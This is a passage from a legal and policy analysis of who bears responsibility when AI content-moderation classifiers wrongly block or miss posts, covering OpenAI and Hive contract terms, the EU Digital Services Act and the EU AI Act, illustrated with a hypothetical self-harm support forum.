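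The terms give the provider full recourse against the deployer but give the deployer almost none against the provider. A volunteer group can pay an indemnity only from what it owns, so a provider that had paid the $50,000 might recover very little. The indemnity could still hurt the forum well before a judgment, because Hive can take over the defence of a claim at the customer's expense, and the customer can't settle without Hive's consent. If the volunteers wanted to apologise to the member and pay him something quickly, they might have to ask Hive first.

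The woman who posted the recovery story wants her post back and an explanation more than she wants money. The forum can restore the post, but none of these terms requires the provider to explain the classifier's decision, and OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that it will correct defects.

### Changes, records and publicity

If OpenAI makes an update that materially reduces what its services can do, it must notify the customer by email. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice that it is ending the agreement. The update that halved the forum's missed harms and doubled its wrongful blocks would probably not qualify. The volunteers could argue that 99 more blocked posts a day is a reduction in functionality, but OpenAI could answer that the classifier now catches more harm.

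Even if the update qualified, the forum would gain only a right to leave. It couldn't insist on keeping the old model, and five business days is very little time for volunteers to test the new one and find another supplier. Hive reserves the right to change its services "with or without notice" and accepts no liability for doing so.

Customers may have a slightly better claim to the notice periods that OpenAI states for retiring general-purpose models. If that policy counts as documentation, OpenAI's warranty covers it, and a customer given three months' notice instead of six could argue that OpenAI broke the contract. The liability cap would still limit what the customer could recover.

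The terms give deployers little access to evidence. OpenAI gives customers a report on independent audits once a year if they ask, but the audits cover security, not the accuracy of its classifiers. Deployers therefore have to keep their own records. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer advises others to log every moderation result with the user's identity and a request number, so that they have some proof of good conduct if OpenAI bans them. He adds that they don't need to store the message itself without a legal reason. This would keep the most sensitive text out of a self-harm forum's logs, but an auditor couldn't then rerun the classifier on the messages.

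Hive's customers may not disclose its output without written permission. Read literally, this would stop the forum from telling the author that her post scored 0.83 for self-harm, and from publishing the scores behind a test of the classifier. Bluesky shows its users labels that come directly from Hive's scores, so presumably either Bluesky has permission or Hive doesn't regard the labels as its output.

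OpenAI's narrower restriction bars either party from making a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. The volunteers could tell the author privately that OpenAI's service had flagged her story, but they might need permission to post the same explanation for all members. They could publish any test of gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's announcement of that model, ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, argues that organisations should be free to study and modify safety technology as well as use it.

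### "Signals" and automatic blocking

OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". The forum's volunteers let a score block the recovery story, so responsibility for blocking it seems to fall on the forum.

The advice is less clear in context. In the OpenAI guide, it appears in the part about model-generated text, shortly after a warning that even a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. The part about checking other content, which is what the forum does with members' posts, doesn't include the advice. In the guide's introduction, OpenAI suggests using the results to filter content. The service also returns a true-or-false field called "flagged", which OpenAI recommends starting with for "a first-pass decision".

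The advice could mean that a person should look at a post before the service blocks it. Or it could allow the service to block posts automatically, as long as the developer has chosen a rule for acting on OpenAI's verdict, such as blocking every post that scores above 0.8. A reply in *New feature*, apparently from OpenAI's staff, fits the second reading better. It describes the scores as a way for developers to enforce their own policies, especially when a result "exceeds a chosen threshold".

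The difference could matter legally. OpenAI's service terms require customers to use its interfaces only in accordance with the documentation, and its warranty applies only to customers who keep to the agreement. On the first reading, OpenAI could argue that a forum that blocks posts automatically has broken the contract and lost the warranty, which was its only promise about quality. The argument is weak, because the same guide suggests filtering, and courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them. Still, a volunteer who skimmed a technical guide would not expect it to contain a contractual duty.

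Whether or not it is legally binding, a provider's advice can fairly shift responsibility to a deployer only if the deployer could have prevented the harm by following it. This is partly true of the recovery story. A volunteer who read the story would have seen that the rules allow it. Even if the forum couldn't review every flagged post, it could have reviewed those just above its threshold, or put a warning on them until someone had time to review them. If the forum knew the scores were unreliable and still chose to block posts instantly, it should be held responsible for that choice.

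OpenAI's advice would not have helped with the missed post, because the classifier gave it a low score and it would never have appeared in a queue of flagged posts. To find it, the volunteers would have had to read the 9,811 posts that the classifier lets through each day, which would take 327 hours at two minutes each. The advice therefore can't justify blaming the forum for missed harm, although the contract still makes the forum responsible for it.

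The provider also remains responsible for how accurate its scores are. If a model consistently misclassifies exceptions, a human reviewer may catch some of the mistakes, but the provider is still supplying misleading scores. The error rate for the kind of post under review is much more useful to a reviewer than general advice to be careful.

### The case for these terms

Providers have good reasons not to guarantee results. They don't choose a forum's threshold for flagging posts or decide whether a flagged post gets a warning or is removed, and they can't know what share of the forum's posts break the rules. A classifier's precision varies with that share, so a promise about precision would depend mostly on facts that the forum controls.

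Compensation would also be expensive. A provider that paid the forum $1 for each of 99 wrongful blocks a day would owe it about $36,000 a year. No provider could offer a free service on those terms, and small communities that can't afford to pay would lose their classifier. This argument is less persuasive for Hive, which charges for its services and keeps its $100 cap however much a customer spends.

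Hive may also know more about its customers' content than the argument suggests. Unless a customer has agreed otherwise in writing, Hive can have its workers review the content by hand, for instance to check the model's predictions. It can also use customers' content to improve its services, whereas OpenAI promises not to train on customers' content without explicit agreement. A Hive worker who checked the recovery story might notice that the classifier had mislabeled it, but the terms don't require Hive to tell the forum.

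A deployer such as the forum can reply that it didn't choose the training data, can't inspect a hosted model and had no say in the contract. OpenAI forbids customers to reverse engineer its services, and Hive has a similar ban that expressly covers its machine learning models. It seems unfair to make the forum solely responsible for evaluating a classifier while denying it much of the information it needs to do so.

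This reply is strongest where a better term would put little burden on the provider. A provider could promise to identify the model behind each score, publish error rates on a fixed set of posts and tell customers when those rates change, though it can't promise that the forum will never block a recovery story. It could do all this and still cap damages. A deployer can also avoid the hosted terms by running gpt-oss-safeguard itself. The volunteers would then have full control of the model, but they would lose even OpenAI's promise that the service matches its documentation.

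Large customers can sometimes get different terms. Any separate agreement with Hive overrides its standard terms where the two conflict, so Bluesky's claims may not be limited to $100. Customers can also ask Hive for a custom model or a new feature in an existing one, for example to distinguish healed scars from fresh wounds. Hive alone decides whether the request is feasible, and it owns the result even if the customer proposed the distinction.

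Terms that OpenAI has offered to US federal agencies suggest that some clauses are hard to change. An older version, published by the reseller Carahsoft, attaches a copy of OpenAI's privacy page, presumably so that later edits to the website don't change the agreement, but it still makes the agency "solely responsible" for all use of the output. In a later version, OpenAI also keeps the right to update its services periodically. Individual agencies may have negotiated further concessions, but under the published terms the federal government has much the same responsibility for checking a classifier's verdicts as a forum run by volunteers.

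## What the Digital Services Act requires of the platform

The forum's contract with its provider can settle which of them bears a loss, but it can't take away the legal rights of the forum's members. In the European Union, many of the rights to challenge a moderation decision come from the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024. These rights apply against the platform, so a user whose post is blocked can demand reasons from the platform but not from the company whose model scored the post.

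### Why the duties fall on the platform

The Act applies to three kinds of intermediary services: those that carry information, those that make temporary copies of it, and hosts, which store it. A host is an online platform if it also makes the information available to the public at its users' request. The Act defines content moderation as what these services do, with or without automation, to find and act on illegal content or content that breaches their terms. A platform that blocks a post because of a score it bought from a classifier provider is therefore the moderator under the Act.

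Focusing on the platform leaves out many of the businesses involved in moderation. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, observes that few services keep moderation entirely in-house. A newspaper may hire a company to hide hate speech on its social media page, and even a personal blog probably uses somebody else's spam filter. He expects the Act to speed up outsourcing.

A classifier provider doesn't normally carry messages between users, and the author of a post hasn't asked it to store anything. It might count as a host if it keeps posts for its customers, for instance in a searchable log. According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025), some of the Act's moderation rules apply to businesses that users never see, such as cloud services. Even then, the author would have no right to an explanation from the provider, because the provider's customer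 would be the platform, not the author, and returning a score doesn't restrict anybody's post.

The Act may apply differently to a classifier's builder that belongs to the same corporate group as the platform. When the European Commission fined X, it addressed the decision to X's main EU company, two parent companies and Elon Musk. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission treated several legal entities as one provider because they formed a single economic unit. A parent company that supplied a classifier to its own platform might fall within that unit, but an independent supplier, as Hive is to Bluesky, would not.

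Independent providers have to answer regulators' questions. When the Commission investigates a very large platform, it can demand information from any other business that may be "reasonably aware" of the suspected infringement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022, recital 141). It can also require access to algorithms and explanations of them. Misleading answers can lead to fines of up to 1% of annual turnover. National regulators can question other businesses too. The platform has no such power, so if it wants to know why its classifier suddenly removed thousands of posts, it has to rely on its contract or the provider's goodwill.

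### From the terms to the complaint

The Act exempts small services from some of its duties, so suppose that a company with 200 employees runs a support community in the EU. The community has the same policy, classifier and traffic as the volunteers' forum, and the company has just blocked a member's recovery story.

The company had duties under the Act before she wrote the story. Article 14 requires its terms to explain in plain language how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review. The company must also apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Article 14 doesn't require the company to name the classifier's provider.

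Husovec argues that the Act limits how companies interpret their rules much more than what rules they write. A user therefore has a better case against an interpretation error than against a policy error. A post about throwing away razor blades breaks a policy that forbids naming any implement, and the company is largely free to keep that rule. But if the policy plainly allows accounts of relapse and the company blocks one, it has misapplied its own terms, and blaming another company's model for the misreading would be a weak defense.

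A single mistake doesn't prove a lack of diligence, because every moderation system makes mistakes. But if the company lets a classifier block posts automatically without checking it on real traffic, and more than half of the blocked posts are harmless, the company would probably struggle to show that it acted diligently. The duty gives the company a reason to run the tests that its contract already makes it responsible for.

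Article 14 is less useful against silent updates. It requires the company to tell users about significant changes to its terms, but a model update changes verdicts without changing the terms. Users therefore get no notice of the update under this rule, even if the company was told about it.

Once the company blocks the story, it must send the author a statement of reasons under Article 17. The statement has to cover:

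- what the company did to the post and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts it relied on;
- whether it used automation to find the post or to decide what to do with it;
- which rule or law the post broke, and why;
- how the author can challenge the decision.

The classifier may supply little of this information, since many models return only a score, a digit or a category that isn't one of the company's rules. A person could write each explanation, but for 189 blocked posts a day that is nearly a full-time job. Copying a model's written reasoning into the statement would be quicker, but if that reasoning included a made-up rule, the company would be giving the author a false reason.

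Hive's ban on disclosing its output needn't prevent compliance, because the platform can say that it used automation without giving the score. The conflict is sharper if the platform based its decision only on the score. It would then have to describe the score, which its contract requires it to keep confidential, and the contract wouldn't excuse an inadequate statement of reasons.

Online platforms also send their statements of reasons, stripped of personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Each entry records whether the platform found the content automatically and whether it automated the decision fully, partly or not at all. The entries have no field for the classifier's provider. If one provider's update caused wrongful blocks on hundreds of platforms, researchers might see the totals rise but couldn't use the database to trace the increase to that provider.

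A high automated share also doesn't show how many of the automated decisions were wrong, and a "partly automated" decision could involve anything from careful human review to one click to accept the model's recommendation.

Under Article 20, the author has at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. If her complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the company must restore it without undue delay. The company may fully automate its first decision, but it must have appropriately qualified staff supervise its decision on her complaint and can't make that decision "solely on the basis of automated means" (as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

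The staff can compare the story with the policy without the provider's help, so complying with Article 20 can correct the individual decision and leave the classifier unchanged. How much attention each complaint must get is unclear. In the X case, which concerned paid "verified" badges, the Commission calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account, which Fabbri's article describes as too short to verify an identity. A platform whose staff approved the classifier's outputs at a similar speed might face the same criticism.

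The latest enforcement on complaints concerns Meta. In October 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made commitments by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files.

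A text box could help the recovery story's author by letting her explain that the sentence about cutting describes how she felt years ago. A reviewer might miss this if the platform showed only the flagged words. These commitments improve the evidence available on appeal, but they don't improve the accuracy of the classifier that made the first decision.

### Outside the company

If the complaint fails, the author can take it to an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith and pays the fees if it loses, but the result isn't binding. The provider isn't a party, although its misreading may have caused the dispute.

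The share of decisions that a dispute body reverses is a poor measure of a platform's overall accuracy. Most people never take their case to such a body, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. If everyone with an obviously harmless post won at the complaint stage, the dispute body would see only the difficult cases, and its reversal rate might fall even though the classifier had not improved.

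She can also go to court, as one user of X did in Amsterdam. Article 54 lets users seek compensation from an intermediary service for a loss caused by its breach of the Act. She would have to prove a breach, such as a missing statement of reasons, and show that it caused her loss. A wrong verdict from the classifier may not be enough on its own. National law decides whether she can claim money for missing a few days of support from other members. Article 54 gives her no claim against the classifier's provider.

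### How much of this applies to the forum

The volunteers' forum may fall outside the Act if nobody funds it and it has only a handful of European members. The Act covers only services that are normally provided for payment and have a substantial connection to the EU. The payment needn't come from users. A website that is accessible from France doesn't have a substantial connection for that reason alone.

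If the Act applies, the forum is exempt from some duties because of its size, but not from others. The exemption covers businesses with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. They don't have to publish moderation reports, run a formal complaints system, take part in out-of-court dispute settlement or send statements to the database.

The volunteers still have to describe their moderation in their terms, apply it diligently, let people report illegal content and give reasons to users whose posts they restrict. So if they restrict the recovery story, they must tell its author why. Article 12, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires them to give her a contact point that does "not solely rely on automated tools". She can use it to ask a volunteer to look again, but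 the article doesn't oblige the volunteer to decide her complaint in a particular way.

If a volunteer personally approves each new member, the forum doesn't make posts available to the public in the Act's sense, so it isn't an online platform. It is still a host, so it must give reasons. A support group might screen its members for their safety without realising that this changes its legal category.

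The exemption is sensible, since a handful of volunteers can't run an appeals department. But it leaves the author of the recovery story with fewer remedies on the services least able to check their classifiers. The provider may serve hundreds of exempt forums, but the Act doesn't consider their combined size.

### What counts as an error

The company with 200 employees has to publish a moderation report at least once a year under Article 15. The report must describe any automated moderation, its purpose and its safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The article doesn't set a formula for these indicators, so they depend heavily on what the company counts.

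With the forum's traffic, the classifier wrongly blocks 99 posts and misses 10 violations a day. Suppose that 5 of the 99 authors complain and all of them win. The company could calculate at least four error rates for that day:

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong result, as a share of all posts | 109 of 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Blocks reversed after a complaint, as a share of all blocks | 5 of 189 | 2.6% |
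| Violations let through, as a share of all violations | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Harmless posts, as a share of all blocks | 99 of 189 | 52% |

Each figure is correct, but a platform that reports only reversals will look better if it makes complaining difficult, because errors that nobody challenges, including most missed harm, aren't counted. To find the last two rates, the company has to pay people to read random samples of blocked and unblocked posts.

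A small error rate can also affect many people. Husovec cites a three-month period in which Facebook took down 914.5 million pieces of content. If 1% of those removals had been mistakes, Facebook would have wrongly removed about 9 million pieces.

The company doesn't need the provider's accuracy figures for this, but it does need to know when the model changed. Suppose the provider's update, which halved missed harm and doubled wrongful blocks, arrives halfway through the year. Harmless posts made up 52% of blocks before it and 68% after it. The annual figure would be about 62%, which doesn't match the rate for either model.

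### Very large platforms

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services with these duties on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The three services have until January 2027 to comply.

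Under Article 34, these services must assess at least once a year how their design, algorithms and moderation systems contribute to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, minors and mental health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against these risks, for example by testing and adapting algorithms or changing how moderation works.

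This makes patterns of error more important than individual mistakes. If a classifier repeatedly mistakes a community's reclaimed slurs for abuse, restoring posts one at a time doesn't reduce the risk. The platform would have to change its policy, threshold or review process, or persuade the provider to retrain the model. The platform can find the pattern by testing the classifier on posts from its own service, but it may not learn why the pattern exists or whether the provider already knew about it.

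A very large platform must also assess risks before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on them. It is debatable whether a replacement model counts as such a function, but a platform can't assess a change in advance if it learns about it only afterwards. Pinning the model to a fixed version helps if the provider offers one, which the Act doesn't require.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditors must get access to all relevant data and premises, and regulators can separately require the platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. The platform can open its own logs and offices to auditors, but it can't give them access to a provider's servers unless the provider agrees. OpenAI's standard terms give a customer only a report on security audits. The auditors could still test the classifier by sending it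 posts, and they could inspect the model itself if the platform ran an open-weight model.

The Act gives platforms no right to demand help from their provider with any of these duties. How much that matters varies:

| Duty | Who owes it | What the provider could supply | Can the platform comply without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe moderation in the terms (Article 14) | All intermediary services | A description of the tool and notice of changes | Mostly |
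| Give reasons (17) | All hosts | The rule behind the verdict | Yes, if a person reads the post |
| Decide complaints (20) | Online platforms, except small ones | The model version and what it relied on | Yes |
| Publish error rates (15) | Intermediary services, except small ones | Dates of model changes | Yes, with its own samples |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (34, 35) | Very large services | Known weaknesses and warning of updates | Partly |
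| Undergo an audit (37) | Very large services | Access to the model and its test records | Partly, if the provider hosts the model |

The platforms that most need a provider's cooperation are also the largest customers, so they have the best chance of getting it written into a contract. A platform could refuse to buy from a provider that won't assist its auditors. That would help the forum only if the provider then offered everyone the same information.

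A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By the end of August 2026, fines under the Act had reached €870 million, including €550 million for the shopping site AliExpress in July, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. X's €120 million fine concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not posts it had wrongly blocked or missed.

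The Commission has begun to examine the quality of risk assessments. In July 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had not adequately assessed how the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook could affect users' wellbeing (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). That investigation covers features such as infinite scroll, but in a similar case about moderation, regulators would have to examine what the platform knew about its classifier, and could then use their power to question the provider.

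### When the system misses harm

Under the Act, the member who read the post encouraging self-harm is in a much weaker position than the one who wrote the recovery story. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor what users post and forbids member states from imposing one, so the forum doesn't break the Act merely because its classifier missed a harmful post.

Liability for the post itself comes from national law, and Article 6 protects hosts that don't know they are storing illegal content. A host loses this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. It also loses protection from damages claims if it knows of facts that make the illegality obvious. Under older case law of the EU's Court of Justice, the protection doesn't cover a host whose active role gives it knowledge or control of the content.

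A forum doesn't lose the protection just by running a classifier. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* describes a "Good Samaritan" rule for services that look for illegal content on their own initiative. Without this rule, a forum might be legally safer if it never checked anything. But the rule doesn't settle when a score gives the forum knowledge of illegal content. A low score gives it no reason to know that a post is illegal. If a post scores 0.95 for illegal encouragement of suicide and then waits in a review queue for a week, a court might decide that the forum had enough information to act.

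Article 16 requires every host to provide a way to report illegal content. A member's report immediately gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. The forum can't then rely on the classifier's earlier low score. It would take a considerable risk by using the same classifier to dismiss reports automatically, because the model would probably repeat its mistake. Online platforms that aren't exempt must also let people complain if the platform leaves up content they reported.

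For these rights to work, people have to be able to find the reporting form. Meta has committed to cutting the number of clicks needed to reach it from between 11 and 20 to two, and to separating reports of illegal content from reports of rule-breaking. That distinction matters for the forum because whether encouraging self-harm is illegal depends on the country. Where it is legal, the post may break the forum's rules without triggering the duties that follow a report of illegal content.

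Some duties are more specific. Under a separate EU regulation, a host that receives an official order to remove terrorist content has one hour to comply. The Court of Justice has allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory, but the order must be specific enough that automated tools can find the posts without the host having to assess them independently. Determining whether a new post encourages self-harm takes much more judgment than searching for a known statement.

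Compensation under Article 54 is therefore most plausible when the forum knew about the post or ignored a proper report. If nobody reported it and the classifier gave it a low score, the injured member probably has no claim under the Act, even though the classifier made a serious mistake.

### Chatbots

ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine under the Act, the first AI chatbot with that status. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can search the web to do so. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many conversations don't involve a search, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

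Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about an urge to hurt herself and the service blocks her message. The search-engine designation doesn't by itself entitle her to a statement of reasons under Article 17, which applies to hosts, or a formal complaint under Article 20, which applies to online platforms. She could argue that ChatGPT hosts her conversations because it stores them at her request, but she would also have to show that refusing a prompt is a restriction that Article 17 covers. Her argument is easier if OpenAI suspends her account, which Article 17 expressly covers.

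Accounts of ChatGPT's earlier status also differ. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission and OpenAI have treated it as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* says that the duties of online platforms applied as well. If so, users of some ChatGPT functions might have a right to complain, but a private chat fits the definition of a platform poorly because it isn't available to the public.

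The designation may still help users indirectly. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system. If so, the risk assessment could cover filters that often block people seeking help, as well as filters that let dangerous answers through. Other chatbots that search the web could receive the same designation if they reach 45 million monthly users.

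The Commission designated ChatGPT, not every OpenAI product, so the designation doesn't make OpenAI's moderation service a regulated service when the forum uses it. If ChatGPT relied on the same classifier, auditors might examine it there and find a weakness that also affects the forum, but the Act wouldn't require OpenAI to tell the volunteers.

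## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The Digital Services Act places nearly all of its duties on the platform. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats AI more like a product, so it sets duties for both those who build an AI system and those who use it. But the Act requires little of either party for most content classifiers, because its heaviest duties apply to a fixed list of uses that doesn't include content moderation.

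### The two parties under the Act's definitions

Article 3 defines the terms that matter here:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, free or for payment.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.
- The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, as its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation describe it.
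- A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

OpenAI is therefore the provider of its hosted moderation service, and the forum is a deployer. The volunteers run a service for strangers, so it would be hard for them to argue that they act in a personal, non-professional capacity.

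The roles are harder to assign if the forum downloads gpt-oss-safeguard and builds its own moderation tool around it. OpenAI is still the provider of the model, but the forum has arguably developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use, which would make it both the provider and the deployer of that system. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, confirms that a model and the system built on it can have different providers, each with its own obligations.

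### Why most content classifiers aren't high-risk

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. (A separate rule covers AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.) The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list as exhaustive, so even within the eight areas, only the listed uses are high-risk.

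The forum's classifier detects posts that encourage self-harm, which is not a listed high-risk use. A few listed uses come close. Emotion recognition is high-risk, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the forum's classifier processes only text. AI intended to influence whether or how people vote is also high-risk, but a platform that removes false polling dates isn't trying to sway votes. The Commission's test is the system's intended purpose, regardless of its effects, so a classifier that wrongly removed one party's posts could presumably affect an election without becoming high-risk.

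*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that the Act largely doesn't apply to systems outside its main categories. It also summarises what Article 26 requires of those who use high-risk systems: follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of the input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and stop using it if risks emerge. Monitoring the system and keeping logs would have helped the forum trace its errors, but the Act doesn't require it to do either.

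The story's author can't use Article 86 either. It lets people ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but only if the system is high-risk under Annex III. She has to rely on the reasons that the Digital Services Act requires the forum to give her.

The AI Act's high-risk rules would have been the obvious place to require providers to test their classifiers, but those rules leave out content moderation. The omission is defensible, because a blocked post usually harms its author less than losing a job would, and the platform already has duties under another law. That law, however, doesn't require the classifier's provider to test anything.

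Very large platforms and search engines already have to manage systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act therefore presumes that they meet the corresponding AI Act duties for AI embedded in their services, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. It's unclear how far this presumption goes. A recital explains a law and can't create an exemption by itself. In a footnote to its draft, the European Commission calls the two laws complementary and expects AI embedded in very large platforms to comply with the AI Act's risk-based rules as well. The presumption changes little for an ordinary moderation classifier, because few of the AI Act's duties apply to it.

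### Watching workers and students

A deployer can turn a policy-following classifier into a high-risk system without changing the model. Suppose a company connects a hosted classifier to its internal chat. Its first policy forbids slurs and threats, and the software hides any message that contains them. The personnel department then rewrites the policy to flag messages that show "low commitment" or hostility to managers, and sends each supervisor a weekly count of flagged messages for each team member.

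Annex III lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work, so the new use is high-risk. That classification seems justified, because the classifier could wrongly flag many messages. If the employees send 20,000 messages a day, 20 of which break the new policy, a classifier with the forum's error rates would flag 18 of those and about 200 others. Over 250 working days, the average employee would receive about 125 wrong flags.

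The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft guidelines as keeping the system on the high-risk list even if a manager reviews the flags. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions that a person makes. The company also couldn't avoid the rule by having one model judge the messages and another add up the flags, because the European Commission would treat the two as one system.

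Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or a check on something a person has already finished. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Systems that profile people never qualify, and a system that counts each employee's disloyal messages every week almost certainly profiles them.

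The original policy against slurs is harder to classify. It applies to messages rather than people, and the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the Commission's category excludes monitoring that is done for health and safety or required by another law. But if the company kept the flags and used them at disciplinary hearings, it would be evaluating behaviour, even though the policy had not changed.

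Schools and universities face a similar question, because Annex III also covers AI that monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests. The table applies the Commission's draft to several policies that could all run on one model:

| Policy and use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Hide slurs in staff chat and keep no record of who wrote them | Probably not |
| Count each employee's disloyal messages for a supervisor | Yes |
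| Flag students who pass answers during a supervised online exam | Yes |
| Check one student's messages after an invigilator has become suspicious | Probably not, because of the filter |
| Flag homework that appears to be copied | No |
| Flag bullying in student chat outside tests | Probably not |

The Commission's example of bullying detection is a system that monitors cafeterias and corridors, and monitoring chat seems similar enough to be treated the same way. A school that added a sentence about sharing exam answers to its bullying policy might not realise that this had made its system high-risk.

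### Does writing the policy make the deployer a provider?

Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The company hasn't rebranded or altered the classifier, so it takes on these duties only if the new policy changes the classifier's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

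*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a close parallel. A business connects to a general-purpose chat system, sends it CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist of applicants. CERRE concludes that the business has become the provider of a high-risk system, although it changed nothing in the model. The monitoring policy has the same function as that prompt. This result also makes practical sense, because a classifier provider with thousands of customers can't read all their policies, and only the company knows that it has started to watch its employees.

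The company could reply that the classifier exists to apply its customers' policies. If the provider advertises a model that enforces any policy, a customer who writes one is using the product as intended. The European Commission strongly supports this reply. It says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The classifier would then have been high-risk from the start, so its provider should have assessed it before selling it. The company would be an ordinary deployer with the duties in Article 26. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't help a provider whose examples or sales materials promoted it.

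Article 25 is ambiguous even then. Its rule on changed purposes applies to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", and the provider in this case never classified it that way, so a literal reading might still make the company a provider. But that reading would let a provider pass its duties to its customers by misclassifying its own product, which can't be what the legislators wanted.

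If only the provider could set a system's intended purpose, hardly any deployer could ever change it, and the rule on such changes would almost never apply. This counts against another objection, which relies on that premise to argue that a company that ignores the instructions has misused the system without changing its purpose.

CERRE worries about the opposite extreme. Staff in a personnel department might use a general assistant to summarise CVs while they rank the candidates themselves. If that use were enough to make their employer a provider, a great many deployers would become providers. Apple and Microsoft, among others, supported or advised the series that includes CERRE's paper, and both have a commercial interest in a high threshold for becoming a provider. The concern is still reasonable, but it applies less to the company in the example, which wrote the monitoring purpose into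 its policy.

The answer therefore depends mostly on the provider's own materials:

| How the provider presents the classifier | Provider of the monitoring system | What the original provider owes the company under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| For moderating online communities, with nothing about high-risk uses | Company | Documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing |
| For moderating online communities, with high-risk uses clearly excluded | Company | Nothing |
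| For enforcing any policy in any setting | Original provider | Article 25(2) doesn't apply; the original provider keeps the full duties of a high-risk provider |

The help listed in the first row comes from the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, specified that the original provider must supply technical documentation, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing and validation, where these are relevant. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the company to report the changed purpose, so the original provider may not know it owes any help.

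The company is worst off if the provider has excluded high-risk uses. It must then manage the risks, document the system and show that it is accurate, even though it can't inspect the model and the provider can decline to help. A provider loses little by excluding high-risk uses if it never wanted customers of that kind, so many will probably do it. It is less certain how they must do it. CERRE asks where the restriction has to appear and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards. gpt-oss-safeguard raises a further difficulty because its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use without excluding the monitoring of workers. A warning against that use in OpenAI's documentation would be hard to reconcile with the licence.

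### What suppliers of components must give

The provider of a high-risk system usually buys some of the system's parts. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the parts this rule covers.

If the company is now the provider of its monitoring system, it would need at least the classifier's error rates and known weaknesses (with employees writing in a second language, for instance), and notice before the model changes. OpenAI's standard terms would hardly be enough. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may publish template contract terms, but these would be voluntary.

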